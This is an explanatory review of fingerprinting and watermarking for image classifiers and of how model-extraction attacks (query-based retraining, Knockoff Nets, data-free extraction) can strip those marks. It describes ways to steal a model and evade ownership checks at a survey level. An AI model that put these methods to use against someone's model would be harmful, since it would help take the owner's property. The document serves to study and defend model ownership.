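# Whether model fingerprints survive extraction by distillation, and how the attacker's data affects their removal

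## What it means for a fingerprint to survive extraction

Model fingerprinting is a way to test whether one machine-learning model is a copy of another. The owner of a model picks a set of inputs, records its answers, and later gives the same inputs to a suspect model. If the suspect gives the recorded answers far more often than an unrelated model would, the owner has evidence of copying. Copying is fairly easy to detect when a thief has taken the model's files, but much harder when the thief has only trained a new model on the original's answers.

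Suppose a company builds a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, and sells access to it over the internet, charging per query. A rival firm sends it 50,000 pictures and trains its own classifier on those pictures and the answers it gets back. Some months later, the rival opens a cheaper service. The company suspects that its classifier was copied, but it can't look inside the rival's machines. It can only open an account with the rival and send pictures of its own.

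Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell query access to models, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. A rival that builds a new model from an existing model's answers to queries is carrying out model extraction. These attacks differ mostly in how the attacker chooses the queries and uses the replies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists model extraction among the attacks on privacy.

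### The models, their answers and the marks on them

The company's model is the source model. The rival's is a surrogate model, meaning one derived from the source, here by training on its answers. The most important measurements for this question come from *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019). Its definition of a surrogate includes copies of copies, as well as versions that an attacker has fine-tuned (trained a little further) or pruned (stripped of some parts).

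A reference model does the same task as the source model but is not derived from it. Its maker trained it from scratch on correct labels, possibly using the same images as the source model's owner. Fingerprinting is difficult because it must not flag a reference model as a copy, even though two models trained independently on the same public dataset give the same outputs for many inputs.

Terminology varies between papers. For example, "target model" means the model the attacker copies in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, but the suspect model in the paper by Lukas and colleagues.

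A classifier computes a probability for every class it knows. For a blurry picture of a lorry, these might be 0.70 for truck, 0.25 for automobile and 0.05 spread over the other eight classes. A service can return the whole list, called a soft label, or only the top class, "truck", called a hard label. Someone copying the model learns more from a soft label because it includes the probabilities of the other classes. The owner can later check for the fingerprint using hard labels alone, as Lukas and colleagues do by comparing only the top class.

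White-box access means having the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and weights (the numbers it learned in training). Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. The company has white-box access to its own model and black-box access to the rival's.

The company might have prepared for this by planting a watermark, a signal that an owner deliberately puts in a model or its outputs. For instance, it could have trained its classifier to answer "ship" whenever a certain small sticker appears in the corner of a picture. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) distinguishes between watermarks that an owner reads from a model's internal parameters and those read by sending the model such trigger inputs and checking its replies. The sticker would be the second kind, which the paper calls a black-box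 watermark.

A model's owner takes a fingerprint from the finished model without changing it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that this matters for a model that has already been released or leaked, because it is then too late to add a watermark. The drawback is that the owner can't choose the signal, as they could with a watermark, and has to rely on whatever peculiarities the model already has.

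### Why the inputs are pictures that the model gets wrong

Ordinary pictures make a poor fingerprint. If the company sends a clear photograph of a truck and the rival's service returns "truck", that shows only that the service works. Lukas and colleagues point out that nobody could tell two perfectly accurate models apart from the top class alone. A fingerprint that uses only the top class therefore has to rely on the model's mistakes.

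Adversarial examples are a ready supply of them. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate alteration that makes a model get it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs. Every possible picture can be thought of as a point in a very large space. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. A slight change to the pixels moves the point slightly. If the attacker picks the direction well, the point crosses a border while a human viewer still sees the same object. For a picture $x$ with correct class $y$ and a classifier $f$, the attacker looks for a small alteration $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong class $t$ and looks for a $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) = t$.

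*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on the observation that decision boundaries differ even between models trained on the same dataset. One model may therefore classify an altered image of a truck as a ship while another still classifies it as a truck. If the alteration misleads both models, the example transfers.

For a fingerprint to survive extraction, the second model has to make the same mistake as the first. Lukas and colleagues require the same mistake, rather than just any mistake, because a network with random, untrained weights would also get the altered pictures wrong without being a copy. The owner therefore needs altered pictures whose particular wrong answer transfers to surrogates but not to independent models. Lukas and colleagues call these conferrable adversarial examples. The owner finds them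 using copies and independent models trained for this purpose.

### The image collections in the experiments

Most of the image experiments use three public datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images. A university group can afford to train dozens of models on images that small.

CIFAR-10 is the oldest of them. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The standard split uses 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

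Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, built CINIC-10 by adding 210,000 images from ImageNet, a large database of photographs, to the 60,000 in CIFAR-10. They shrank the added images to the same size and kept the same ten classes, so over three quarters of the collection is new pictures of the same kinds of object. The added images are noisier and not always centred on their subject, and the deer class includes some cows and goats. Darlow and colleagues present this difference as useful because it lets researchers measure how well a model trained on CIFAR pictures handles ImageNet pictures of the same things. The filenames record where each image came from, so an experimenter can use the two parts separately. This matters in extraction experiments because an attacker who holds all of CINIC-10 also holds every picture that an owner could have taken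 from CIFAR-10.

ImageNet32 is broader. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank the standard ImageNet training and validation images and kept all 1,000 classes. The hundred classes that Lukas and colleagues selected for one experiment include golf balls, hot dogs, lipstick and stingrays. An attacker who sends such pictures to a ten-class model still gets answers, because the model must assign every image to one of its own classes, such as airplane, frog or truck.

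The datasets also differ in difficulty, so an accuracy figure means little unless the dataset is named. The best network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on ImageNet32 ranked the correct class first for about 59% of images. Darlow and colleagues measured about 90% accuracy on CINIC-10 with ResNet-18, a common network design.

For an owner who trained on CIFAR-10, the three collections form a rough scale of data mismatch, the difference between the attacker's extraction data and the owner's training data. Other CIFAR-10 pictures are similar to the owner's. CINIC-10 has the same classes but mostly different pictures, and ImageNet32 also has mostly different subjects.

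### The test of survival

A fingerprint survives an extraction attack if surrogates often give the recorded answers, reference models rarely do, and the surrogates are accurate enough to make the extraction worthwhile.

The quantity behind the first two conditions is the match rate. If the fingerprint consists of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with recorded answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the match rate of a suspect model $S$ is

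$$\text{match rate}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the suspect gives the recorded answer and 0 if it does not. The owner fixes a verification threshold in advance and declares a suspect a surrogate if its match rate reaches that line.

A high match rate on its own does not prove copying, because honestly built models may match just as often. Suppose the company has 100 fingerprint pictures and the rival's service gives the recorded answer on 90 of them. Suppose the company also tests several classifiers that other people built honestly, and these match on 88 pictures on average. If an honest model has an 88% chance of matching on each picture, independently of the others, it will match on 90 or more about one time in three, so the rival's score is weak evidence of copying. If honest models instead matched on 50 pictures on average,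 a score of 90 would be very strong evidence, because an honest model would almost never reach it by chance. Even a score of 75 would then be hard to explain away.

The 88% figure is invented but plausible. In an early version of their paper, Lukas and colleagues used the standard Carlini-Wagner attack to make adversarial examples on a CINIC-10 model, then tested them on independently trained models. On average, those models gave the same wrong answer as the source model about 86% of the time. A fingerprint made of such examples would match nearly every surrogate, but also many independently trained models.

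Choosing pictures that avoid this separates surrogates from reference models. On the hundred ImageNet32 classes, the final version of the paper reports match rates of 76% to 100% for surrogates and 34% to 61% for reference models. Any threshold between 61% and 76% sorts those models without error. This 15-percentage-point margin comes from a small number of models, so another classifier that was not extracted could still have a match rate within it.

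Yang and colleagues call the first two conditions robustness and uniqueness. Robustness requires every pirated model to give the recorded answer on every fingerprint input, and uniqueness requires that independent models do not. Nobody can test all possible models, so they estimate both properties from a finite pool of each kind. They also explain why the two conditions conflict. An altered picture just over the source model's decision boundary is likely to be misclassified only by that model, but if copying shifts the boundary slightly, the copy classifies the picture correctly. A picture far beyond the boundary withstands such shifts, but independent models are also more likely to misclassify it.

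Removing a fingerprint means producing a surrogate that is still accurate but whose match rate falls below the threshold. Without the accuracy condition, removal would be trivial. A rival could replace its classifier with one that answers at random, which with ten classes would match on about one fingerprint picture in ten, but no customer would pay for it. In the early version of their paper, Lukas and colleagues claimed complete success against the attacks they tried for surrogates at most five percentage points less accurate than the source model. The choice of limit is partly a commercial judgement, because a copy that is eight points worse may still sell if it costs a tenth as much.

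### Who knows what

The owner knows the source model completely and can train as many practice copies and reference models as the budget allows. The owner knows almost nothing about the suspect model, including which pictures, architecture, and extraction method the attacker used, but must still choose the fingerprint and the threshold.

The ImageNet32 results show why it matters whether the owner knows the suspect's design. The source model was a ResNet20, a small standard design. A copy that was also a ResNet20 matched on 97% of the fingerprint, but a VGG19 copy matched on only 76%. Reference models also varied, from 34% for VGG19 to 61% for MobileNetV2. An owner who knew the suspect was a VGG19 could have set the threshold at 50%, well above the VGG19 reference model and well below the copy. An owner who didn't know would have to set it above 61% to avoid accusing an honest model of another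 design, which leaves much less room below the VGG19 copy's 76%.

Lukas and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who has white-box access to the source model and may have unlimited unlabelled pictures from the same distribution as the owner's. They assume this attacker lacks a large supply of correct labels, because anyone who had one could train a model without copying the owner's. The rival in the example has only queries and answers, so a fingerprint that survived everything the stronger attacker could do would also survive the rival's attempts. However, an experiment can test only some of the possible attacks. Data that resemble the owner's are the best for making an accurate copy, but they may not be the best for removing a fingerprint.

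In recent work, Yang and colleagues and *LiteGuard* (2026) consider a different kind of theft, in which the attacker obtains the model itself, alters it to disguise its origin, and offers it as a black-box service. A lightly altered copy keeps most of the original weights, so a fingerprint's survival in that copy is little evidence that it would survive in a surrogate that never had those weights. Yang and colleagues also include distillation, training a new model to reproduce the stolen one's outputs, among the possible disguises, and that case is much closer to the rival's.

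The attacker can also cheat during the check itself. A service that detected the owner's test images could refuse them or return random answers, which is one reason to keep the alterations too small to notice. An attacker with access to several companies' models for the same task could steal them all and have the copies vote, so that no single owner's mistakes appeared in the answers. Lukas and colleagues exclude this second trick by assuming that the source model is the only one of its kind the attacker can access, which is a strong assumption for a ten-class image classifier in a crowded market.

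## How extraction attacks build a surrogate

The rival that sent 50,000 pictures to the company's classifier and trained a model on the outputs followed the same steps as most extraction attacks. The attacker chooses inputs, sends them to the source model, records its outputs, and trains a new model, the surrogate, on the input-output pairs. In some attacks, the attacker then uses the partly trained surrogate to help choose the next batch of inputs and repeats the process.

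The training itself is ordinary, except that the source model supplies the labels. A surrogate $S$ starts with random weights and computes a probability $S_k(x)$ for each class $k$ of a picture $x$. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k q_k(x)\,\log S_k(x),$$

where $q_k(x)$ is the probability that the source model gave to class $k$. The loss is lowest when the two lists of probabilities are identical. If the service returns only a hard label, the attacker sets $q_k$ to 1 for that class and 0 for all the others.

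An honest developer trains a reference model by minimising the same loss, but with the correct class in place of the source's answer. If the source classifies a picture of a truck as a ship, training pushes a surrogate towards "ship" and a reference model towards "truck". Soft labels also differ from correct labels when the source is right but unsure. A surrogate can resemble its source more than a reference model does only because of these differences in the labels.

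### Extraction and modification

Lukas and colleagues distinguish model extraction from model modification, in which the attacker has a copy of the source's weights and changes some of them, for instance by fine-tuning or pruning. The modified model still behaves much like the source, even on unusual inputs.

In the early version of their paper, Lukas and colleagues found that this resemblance survived fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a CINIC-10 classifier in four ways, using 10,000 images labelled by the source. The mildest way adjusted only the last layer. The harshest replaced the last layer with random weights and then trained the whole network, which cut accuracy from 77% to 67%. The match rate after the harshest was still 98%, and it was no lower after the other three.

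A surrogate built by extraction contains none of the original model's weights, so extraction is a harder test for any ownership mark. Lukas and colleagues cite 2019 work by Shafieinejad and colleagues in which extraction removed two watermarks that their designers had tested only against modification.

Some attacks reconstruct the source model's weights from its answers instead of training a new model. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) do this for networks with a single hidden layer in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Their attack needs the raw scores behind the probabilities, to 64-bit precision. A perfect reconstruction would give the same answer as the source on every possible input, so any fingerprint would survive. But they prove that reconstructing some two-layer networks only 30 units wide would take on the order of $256^{10}$ queries, or about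 $10^{24}$, when each pixel has 256 possible values. The method also doesn't scale to the deep classifiers used in this field, so attackers train a surrogate instead.

### Retraining on the source's answers

The simplest attack is retraining. The attacker collects unlabelled images from roughly the same domain as the owner's, sends each one once to the owner's model, receives a soft or hard label, and trains a surrogate on the pairs. Lukas and colleagues test the hard-label version separately because an owner can defend against extraction by returning only the top class.

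Jagielski and colleagues measured how useful a source model's answers are to an attacker. Their source was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures that outsiders could not obtain. The attacker had only the public ImageNet pictures, without their labels, and trained a large network on the source's answers to a tenth of them, about 130,000. The correct class was among this network's five best guesses for 84.8% of test pictures, slightly more than the 83.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet's correct labels. The result was similar (85.0%) when the source returned only its five highest probabilities out of 1,000, which suggests that withholding the rest would not have protected the owner much.

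In these experiments, Jagielski and colleagues rescaled the soft labels before training on them. If the source gives class $k$ the probability $q_k$, the rescaled label is

$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. The division makes the new values sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the label as it was, and a higher one flattens it.

A three-class classifier might label a picture 0.90 truck, 0.09 automobile and 0.01 ship. Jagielski and colleagues used $T = 1.5$, so each probability is raised to the power 2/3, which gives 0.932, 0.201 and 0.046. Dividing these by their sum, 1.179, gives a new label of 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04.

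After rescaling, "truck" is about 20 times as probable as "ship", down from 90 times. The classes stay in the same order, but the small probabilities now make up more of the loss, so a surrogate is penalized more for ignoring them. Jagielski and colleagues chose 1.5 by random search, so it is a practical setting for one experiment and has no theoretical basis.

### Getting by with fewer queries

Queries cost money, and sending many of them may attract attention. An attacker can make fewer queries by sending only some of the pictures and using the rest unlabelled. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with MixMatch, a training method in which the partly trained surrogate predicts labels for the pictures that the attacker hasn't sent. The attacker had the owner's training pictures but not their labels.

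With 250 queries, the surrogate reached 88.0% accuracy on average, compared with 53.4% for plain retraining on the same number of answers. Plain retraining on 4,000 answers reached only 86.5%. The source's accuracy was 95.8%, so 250 answers were enough to make a fairly good copy of a model trained on 50,000 labelled pictures. Much of the reduction in queries depends on already having so many relevant pictures.

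An attacker who has few pictures can make more, as in an attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker has the source label a small seed set and trains a rough first surrogate on those labels. The attacker then alters each picture slightly, in a direction that changes the surrogate's output quickly, asks the source to label the altered pictures, and trains again on the old and new pairs together. If every picture yields one altered version per round, a seed set of 100 grows to 3,200 after five rounds. The attack works even if the source returns only hard labels.

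This attack built a surrogate in order to fool the source model. According to Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Papernot and colleagues were the first to steal a model in order to craft adversarial examples on the copy and use them against the original. In the early tests by Lukas and colleagues on CINIC-10, this kind of surrogate had a match rate of 97%, compared with 99% for one trained with the soft-label attack of Jagielski and colleagues. These results don't suggest that it copies the source's decision boundaries unusually well, though one might expect it to, because the altered pictures it is trained on probe how the source's answers change between and around the seed pictures.

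### Pictures from another domain

Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), needs much less knowledge of the source model. In the version that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) studies, the attacker doesn't know the source model's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends it a selection of ImageNet pictures, receives the full list of probabilities for each, and fine-tunes a publicly available pre-trained model on the pairs.

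Images unrelated to the source's task can still help train a surrogate. Suppose the source identifies species of birds and the attacker sends it a photograph of a kettle. The classifier might give 0.3 to a round black bird, 0.2 to another with a curved beak, and a little to many others. These scores reveal something about how the classifier responds to shapes and colours. Training the surrogate to match thousands of such answers also affects how it classifies birds. A hard label for the kettle would reveal much less, although Oliynyk and colleagues record that Orekondy and colleagues studied that case too.

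The targets in the original work included classifiers for birds, indoor scenes and eye disease, according to the datasets listed in *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021). The same survey reports that Atli and colleagues later tested the attack against five complex source models. They found that it still worked when the surrogate had a different architecture, provided that both models started from pre-trained networks. This condition matters because an owner who trained from scratch would not meet it.

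Data described as coming from "another domain" is also rarely free of overlap with the target model's domain. A general collection such as ImageNet, for example, contains many pictures of birds, which overlap with the domain of a bird classifier. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some researchers removed overlapping categories from the attacker's data, while others kept them and reported the overlap. In all the papers they put in this group, more than half the attacker's pictures were unrelated to the target model's domain.

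### No pictures at all

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, do without a collection altogether. The attacker trains two networks at once. One is the surrogate. The other is a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures. Both the source and the surrogate classify each generated picture, and the attacker measures how far apart their answers are. Training adjusts the generator to make this gap larger and the surrogate to make it smaller:

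$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $F$ is the source, $S$ the surrogate, $G$ the generator, $z$ the random numbers and $\mathcal{L}$ the gap. The pictures need not look like anything. As the surrogate improves on one kind of picture, the generator moves on to others where the two models still differ.

The gap is a sum of differences between logits, the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Services seldom return logits, so Truong and colleagues approximate them by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average logarithm. For the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, this gives about 2.27, −0.04 and −2.23. The method requires the true logits to average close to zero, as they did in the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked.

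On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy when the gap was measured with logits and 76.7% when it was measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities. Truong and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the divergence's gradients, which guide training but fade as the surrogate gets close to the source.

To train the generator to widen the gap, the attacker needs to know how the source's answer would change if the picture changed, which a black-box service doesn't provide. Truong and colleagues estimate this by sending a picture and a slightly altered version, then comparing the answers. One random alteration per picture gives a crude estimate, but its sign correctly indicates whether that alteration widens or narrows the gap. When they deliberately made the sign wrong half the time, the surrogate's accuracy never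 rose above 20%.

Extraction without pictures takes an enormous number of queries. The surrogate that reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against its source's 95.5%, took 20 million queries, or 400 times the number of pictures in the owner's training set. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent each, those queries would cost $20,000. The 20 million excludes any queries an attacker would use to find good settings. A source trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from street photographs, was much easier to copy. With 2 million queries, the surrogate reached 95.2% accuracy against the source's 96.2%. Lukas and colleagues tested their fingerprint against retraining and the attacks of Jagielski, Papernot and Orekondy, but not against any data-free attack.

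### How recent surveys class the attacks

The survey by Zhao and colleagues groups attacks mainly by the channel through which information leaks. An attacker may exploit a model's answers, its gradients, or physical traces such as running time and power consumption. Training a surrogate on a model's answers is one kind of query-based attack in this scheme.

Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers; others deal with text, including large language models. They sort the image attacks by what the attacker knows. The attacker's data may come from the same distribution as the owner's ("original"), from the same subject area but a different distribution ("problem-domain"), or from an unrelated area ("non-problem-domain"), or the attacker may have no real images ("data-free"). Combining these four cases with three kinds of output (labels,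 probabilities, and explanations or gradients) and with whether the surrogate shares the source's architecture gives 24 scenarios.

Oliynyk and colleagues think only attacks in the same scenario can be compared fairly. A quarter of the scenarios had no papers, and none had more than 11. Researchers have studied problem-domain data the least of the four kinds, although Oliynyk and colleagues think it may be the most realistic case for image classifiers. For example, an attacker copying a classifier that tells trucks from ships can easily find other photographs of trucks and ships but is unlikely to have the owner's collection.

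The categories also group together attackers whose data differs in ways that matter for fingerprints. Oliynyk and colleagues count an attacker's data as original if it comes from the same dataset as the owner's, even when the two share no pictures. In the early experiments by Lukas and colleagues, the owner had 85,000 CINIC-10 pictures and the attacker had 95,000 different ones. That attacker would fall into the same category as one who held the owner's exact training set.

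### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can be a good copy in two senses. Jagielski and colleagues call the share of inputs on which it gives the correct answer its accuracy, and the share on which it gives the source's answer its fidelity. For a set of $M$ test inputs with correct classes $c_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[S(x_i)=c_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[S(x_i)=F(x_i)].$$

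A surrogate's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the source. The two would be equal if the source were always right. When the source makes mistakes, a surrogate can't be perfect on both measures, because matching every answer means repeating those mistakes. Suppose both models are right on 900 of 1,000 pictures. If they make identical mistakes on the same 100 pictures, the surrogate's fidelity is 100%. If they are wrong on entirely different pictures, it is 80%.

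A thief who wants to sell a cheaper service cares about the surrogate's accuracy, but someone checking for a fingerprint cares about its fidelity to the source model. The match rate is that fidelity measured on the fingerprint inputs, all of which the source gets wrong.

Fidelity on ordinary test pictures is a poor substitute for this measurement, because most of the agreement comes from pictures that both models classify correctly. The MixMatch surrogate that Jagielski and colleagues trained with 4,000 CIFAR-10 queries had an accuracy of 93.3% and a fidelity of 94.0%. Both models were right on at most 93.3% of the pictures, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 0.7%. The source was wrong on about 4.3%, so the surrogate repeated at least about a sixth of the source's errors and may have repeated many more.

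Agreement can be much lower on inputs other than ordinary pictures. Jagielski and colleagues extracted the same source model ten times using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures, varied between runs. The extracted models agreed on 93.4% of test pictures. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites this figure as the highest fidelity reached in that study by an attacker with the owner's data and training settings. On adversarial examples made from the source model, agreement was only 67.1%. When two surrogates of one source give different answers, chance in training has decided at least one of those answers, so an owner who picked adversarial examples carelessly would find that many of them fail on any given copy.

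A third measure, transferability, counts how many adversarial examples made on the surrogate also mislead the source. Fingerprinting works in the opposite direction, from the source to the surrogate, and requires both models to predict the same wrong class. Published transferability scores are hard to compare because the largest permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 in the 12 papers for which Oliynyk and colleagues collected settings, and larger alterations generally transfer more easily.

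The early results of Lukas and colleagues are the clearest evidence that higher accuracy doesn't mean higher fidelity on a fingerprint. A ResNet20 surrogate made with Knockoff Nets was 73.0% accurate on CINIC-10, four points below the source, but matched 99% of the fingerprint. Reference models of the same design were more accurate than the source, at about 78%, but matched only 45% to 51%. To remove the fingerprint, an attacker needs a surrogate that, like the reference models, has high accuracy and low agreement with the source's errors. This is difficult because the attacker has few correct labels and must rely for accuracy on the source's answers, which include those errors.

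## What distillation passes on and what it loses

A surrogate trained from scratch learns about its source only through the answers to the attacker's queries. Suppose the company built two versions of its classifier and trained one to answer "ship" whenever a small sticker appears in the corner of a picture. If both versions gave identical answers to the rival's 50,000 pictures, the rival would get the same training set from either. A surrogate of the sticker-trained version would then be no more likely to answer "ship" to pictures with the sticker than a surrogate of the other version.

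If two source models give the same answer to every query the attacker sends, their surrogates can differ only through chance in training. The attacker almost certainly never sends the inputs that make up a fingerprint, so the fingerprint survives extraction only if whatever causes the source's answers to those inputs also affects its answers to the pictures the attacker does send.

### Correct labels and source-specific labels

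Lukas and colleagues trace the difference between surrogates and reference models to the labels they learn from. If the service returns only the top class, the two sets of labels differ only where the source model is wrong. The amount of source-specific information a surrogate learns should therefore depend on how often the source mislabels the attacker's pictures.

Suppose the rival's 50,000 queries are the company's own training pictures, and the classifier labels 99.5% of them correctly. Only the other 250 labels are source-specific. If the rival instead sends 50,000 new pictures of the same kinds of object, and the classifier labels 89.3% of them correctly, 5,350 labels are source-specific, about 21 times as many. The 89.3% is the test accuracy of the CIFAR-10 source model that Lukas and colleagues used. The 99.5% is invented, but networks often fit their training pictures about this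 well. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 on its CIFAR-10 training pictures as nearly perfect.

These counts are rough. Many independent models would also make some of the 5,350 mistakes, such as labeling a blurred cat as a dog, so those mistakes do little to distinguish a surrogate from them. The explanation also assumes that learning the source's mistakes on ordinary pictures moves the surrogate's decision boundaries closer to the source's in other places too, because the fingerprint consists of altered pictures.

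Lukas and colleagues gave some attackers the correct labels for part of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so that fewer of the labels came from the source. The fingerprint's match rate fell as the share of correct labels grew, although the fingerprint still survived when the attacker had correct labels for half the pictures. The surrogates' accuracy stayed between 89.1% and 89.5%. This suggests that the surrogates became less like the source without becoming noticeably better or worse at the task.

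### What soft labels add

Soft labels can be specific to the model that produced them even when the top class is correct. Two independent classifiers might both give a picture a 0.90 probability of being a truck, while one gives most of the remainder to "automobile" and the other to "ship".

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) explain this geometrically, noting that a probability reflects how far a picture is from the decision boundary. For example, a classifier might look only at a picture's brightness $x$, compute the score $z = 2x - 1$, and answer "day" if the score is positive and "night" if it is negative, so its boundary is at $x = 0.5$. An attacker sends it two pictures, with brightness 0.1 and 0.9. If the replies are just "night" and "day", the surrogate's boundary could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, as could the boundary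 of an honest model trained on the same two pictures. If the replies include the scores, −0.8 and 0.8, only one straight line fits both, and it crosses zero at exactly 0.5.

Probabilities would work equally well, because with two classes the attacker can recover the score from the probability $p$ of "day" as $z = \log(p/(1-p))$. Ojha and colleagues extend the argument to linear classifiers with $m$ input numbers. The source's scores on $m + 1$ suitable inputs determine its weights completely. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 numbers, so 3,073 queries would be enough. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, because they aren't linear.

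Soft labels add less when the source is very confident, as it usually is about its own training pictures. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The networks classified nearly all their training pictures correctly and with high confidence. The researchers then tried to distil the averaged probabilities of three such networks into one network. At a temperature of 1, the result was no better than distilling a single network. A temperature of 4, which gives the small probabilities more influence on training, worked well. An attacker can also raise the temperature, but only if the service returns the small probabilities to enough decimal places.

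### Fingerprints taken at the decision boundary

A surrogate may not inherit the source's answers to particular inputs, including those used by *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019), an early fingerprint. *IPGuard* records a set of points close to the source's decision boundary and the class the source assigns to each.

To find such a point, they start from an input $x$ that the source assigns to class $i$, choose another class $j$, and change $x$ step by step to reduce

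$$\max\{0,\; Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\} + \max\{0,\; \max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\},$$

where $Z_i$ is the source's logit for class $i$. The first term reaches zero when class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$, and the second when no third class is ahead of $i$. With $k = 0.1$, for example, the search could stop at a picture with a logit of 5.0 for "truck" and 5.1 for "ship". A larger $k$ places the point further inside the region for $j$, which makes the fingerprint more robust but less unique.

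Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard on CIFAR-10 with 15 modified copies of a ResNet20 and 80 classifiers that were not copies. They made the copies by fine-tuning the source, retraining it after resetting its last layer, or pruning it. They report that IPGuard distinguished the two groups. However, every copy began with most of the source's weights, and therefore with most of its decision boundary.

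Lukas and colleagues tested IPGuard with 100 fingerprint points on surrogates retrained from scratch. On average, the surrogates gave the recorded answer 17.61% of the time and the reference models 16.29%. That difference of about one fingerprint point is almost useless for telling the two groups apart.

They also report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate has a higher match rate than a randomly chosen reference model, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every surrogate has a higher match rate than every reference model. Their own fingerprint, made of conferrable adversarial examples, reached 1.0 in the same test. As Cao and colleagues point out, the AUC doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two groups. It would be 1 even if every surrogate matched on 52 points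 and every reference model on 51, and an owner would find it very hard to set a threshold between them.

IPGuard's failure makes sense because its points lie where the source scores "ship" only slightly above "truck", and the attacker's pictures don't determine the boundary precisely enough to reproduce that margin. Most of the retrained models, copied or not, probably still gave the class that the point started from. Lukas and colleagues wrote their own implementation of IPGuard, and a larger $k$ might have raised the surrogates' match rate, but it would probably have raised the reference models' rate too.

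### Memorised triggers

Black-box watermarks can fail in a similar way. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked three kinds. In the first, the owner adds a logo or text to training pictures and teaches the model to give them all one fixed class. The second replaces the logo with a fixed noise pattern. In the third, the model memorises a set of abstract images, each with an arbitrary class. The attack uses only public data and the source model's answers, without the owner's training pictures, the triggers or the weights. Shafieinejad and colleagues report that it removed the watermarks completely while keeping the models accurate.

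Lukas and Kerschbaum, who later proposed conferrable examples, co-wrote that study, but another paper from the same year reached a similar result. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (2019) reports that distillation removed all the watermarks embedded by existing methods. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) is less conclusive. In some of its tests, an ordinary trigger watermark still worked on more than 75% of triggers after distillation with soft labels. The researchers tried various settings but had difficulty removing the watermark completely, which Shafieinejad and colleagues had managed to do.

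Zhu and colleagues planted five watermarks in CIFAR-10 classifiers, then extracted surrogates with Knockoff Nets, using the classifiers' own training images as queries. Before extraction, each watermark worked on at least 99% of its triggers. On the surrogates, the certified watermark from the 2022 paper worked on only 2.4%. Its guarantee covers small changes to the source model's weights, and a surrogate trained from scratch doesn't have those weights. Entangled Watermark Embedding, an older design, worked on 40.8%, a margin-based watermark on 78.6%, and MEA-Defender, which was designed to withstand extraction, on 87.8%.

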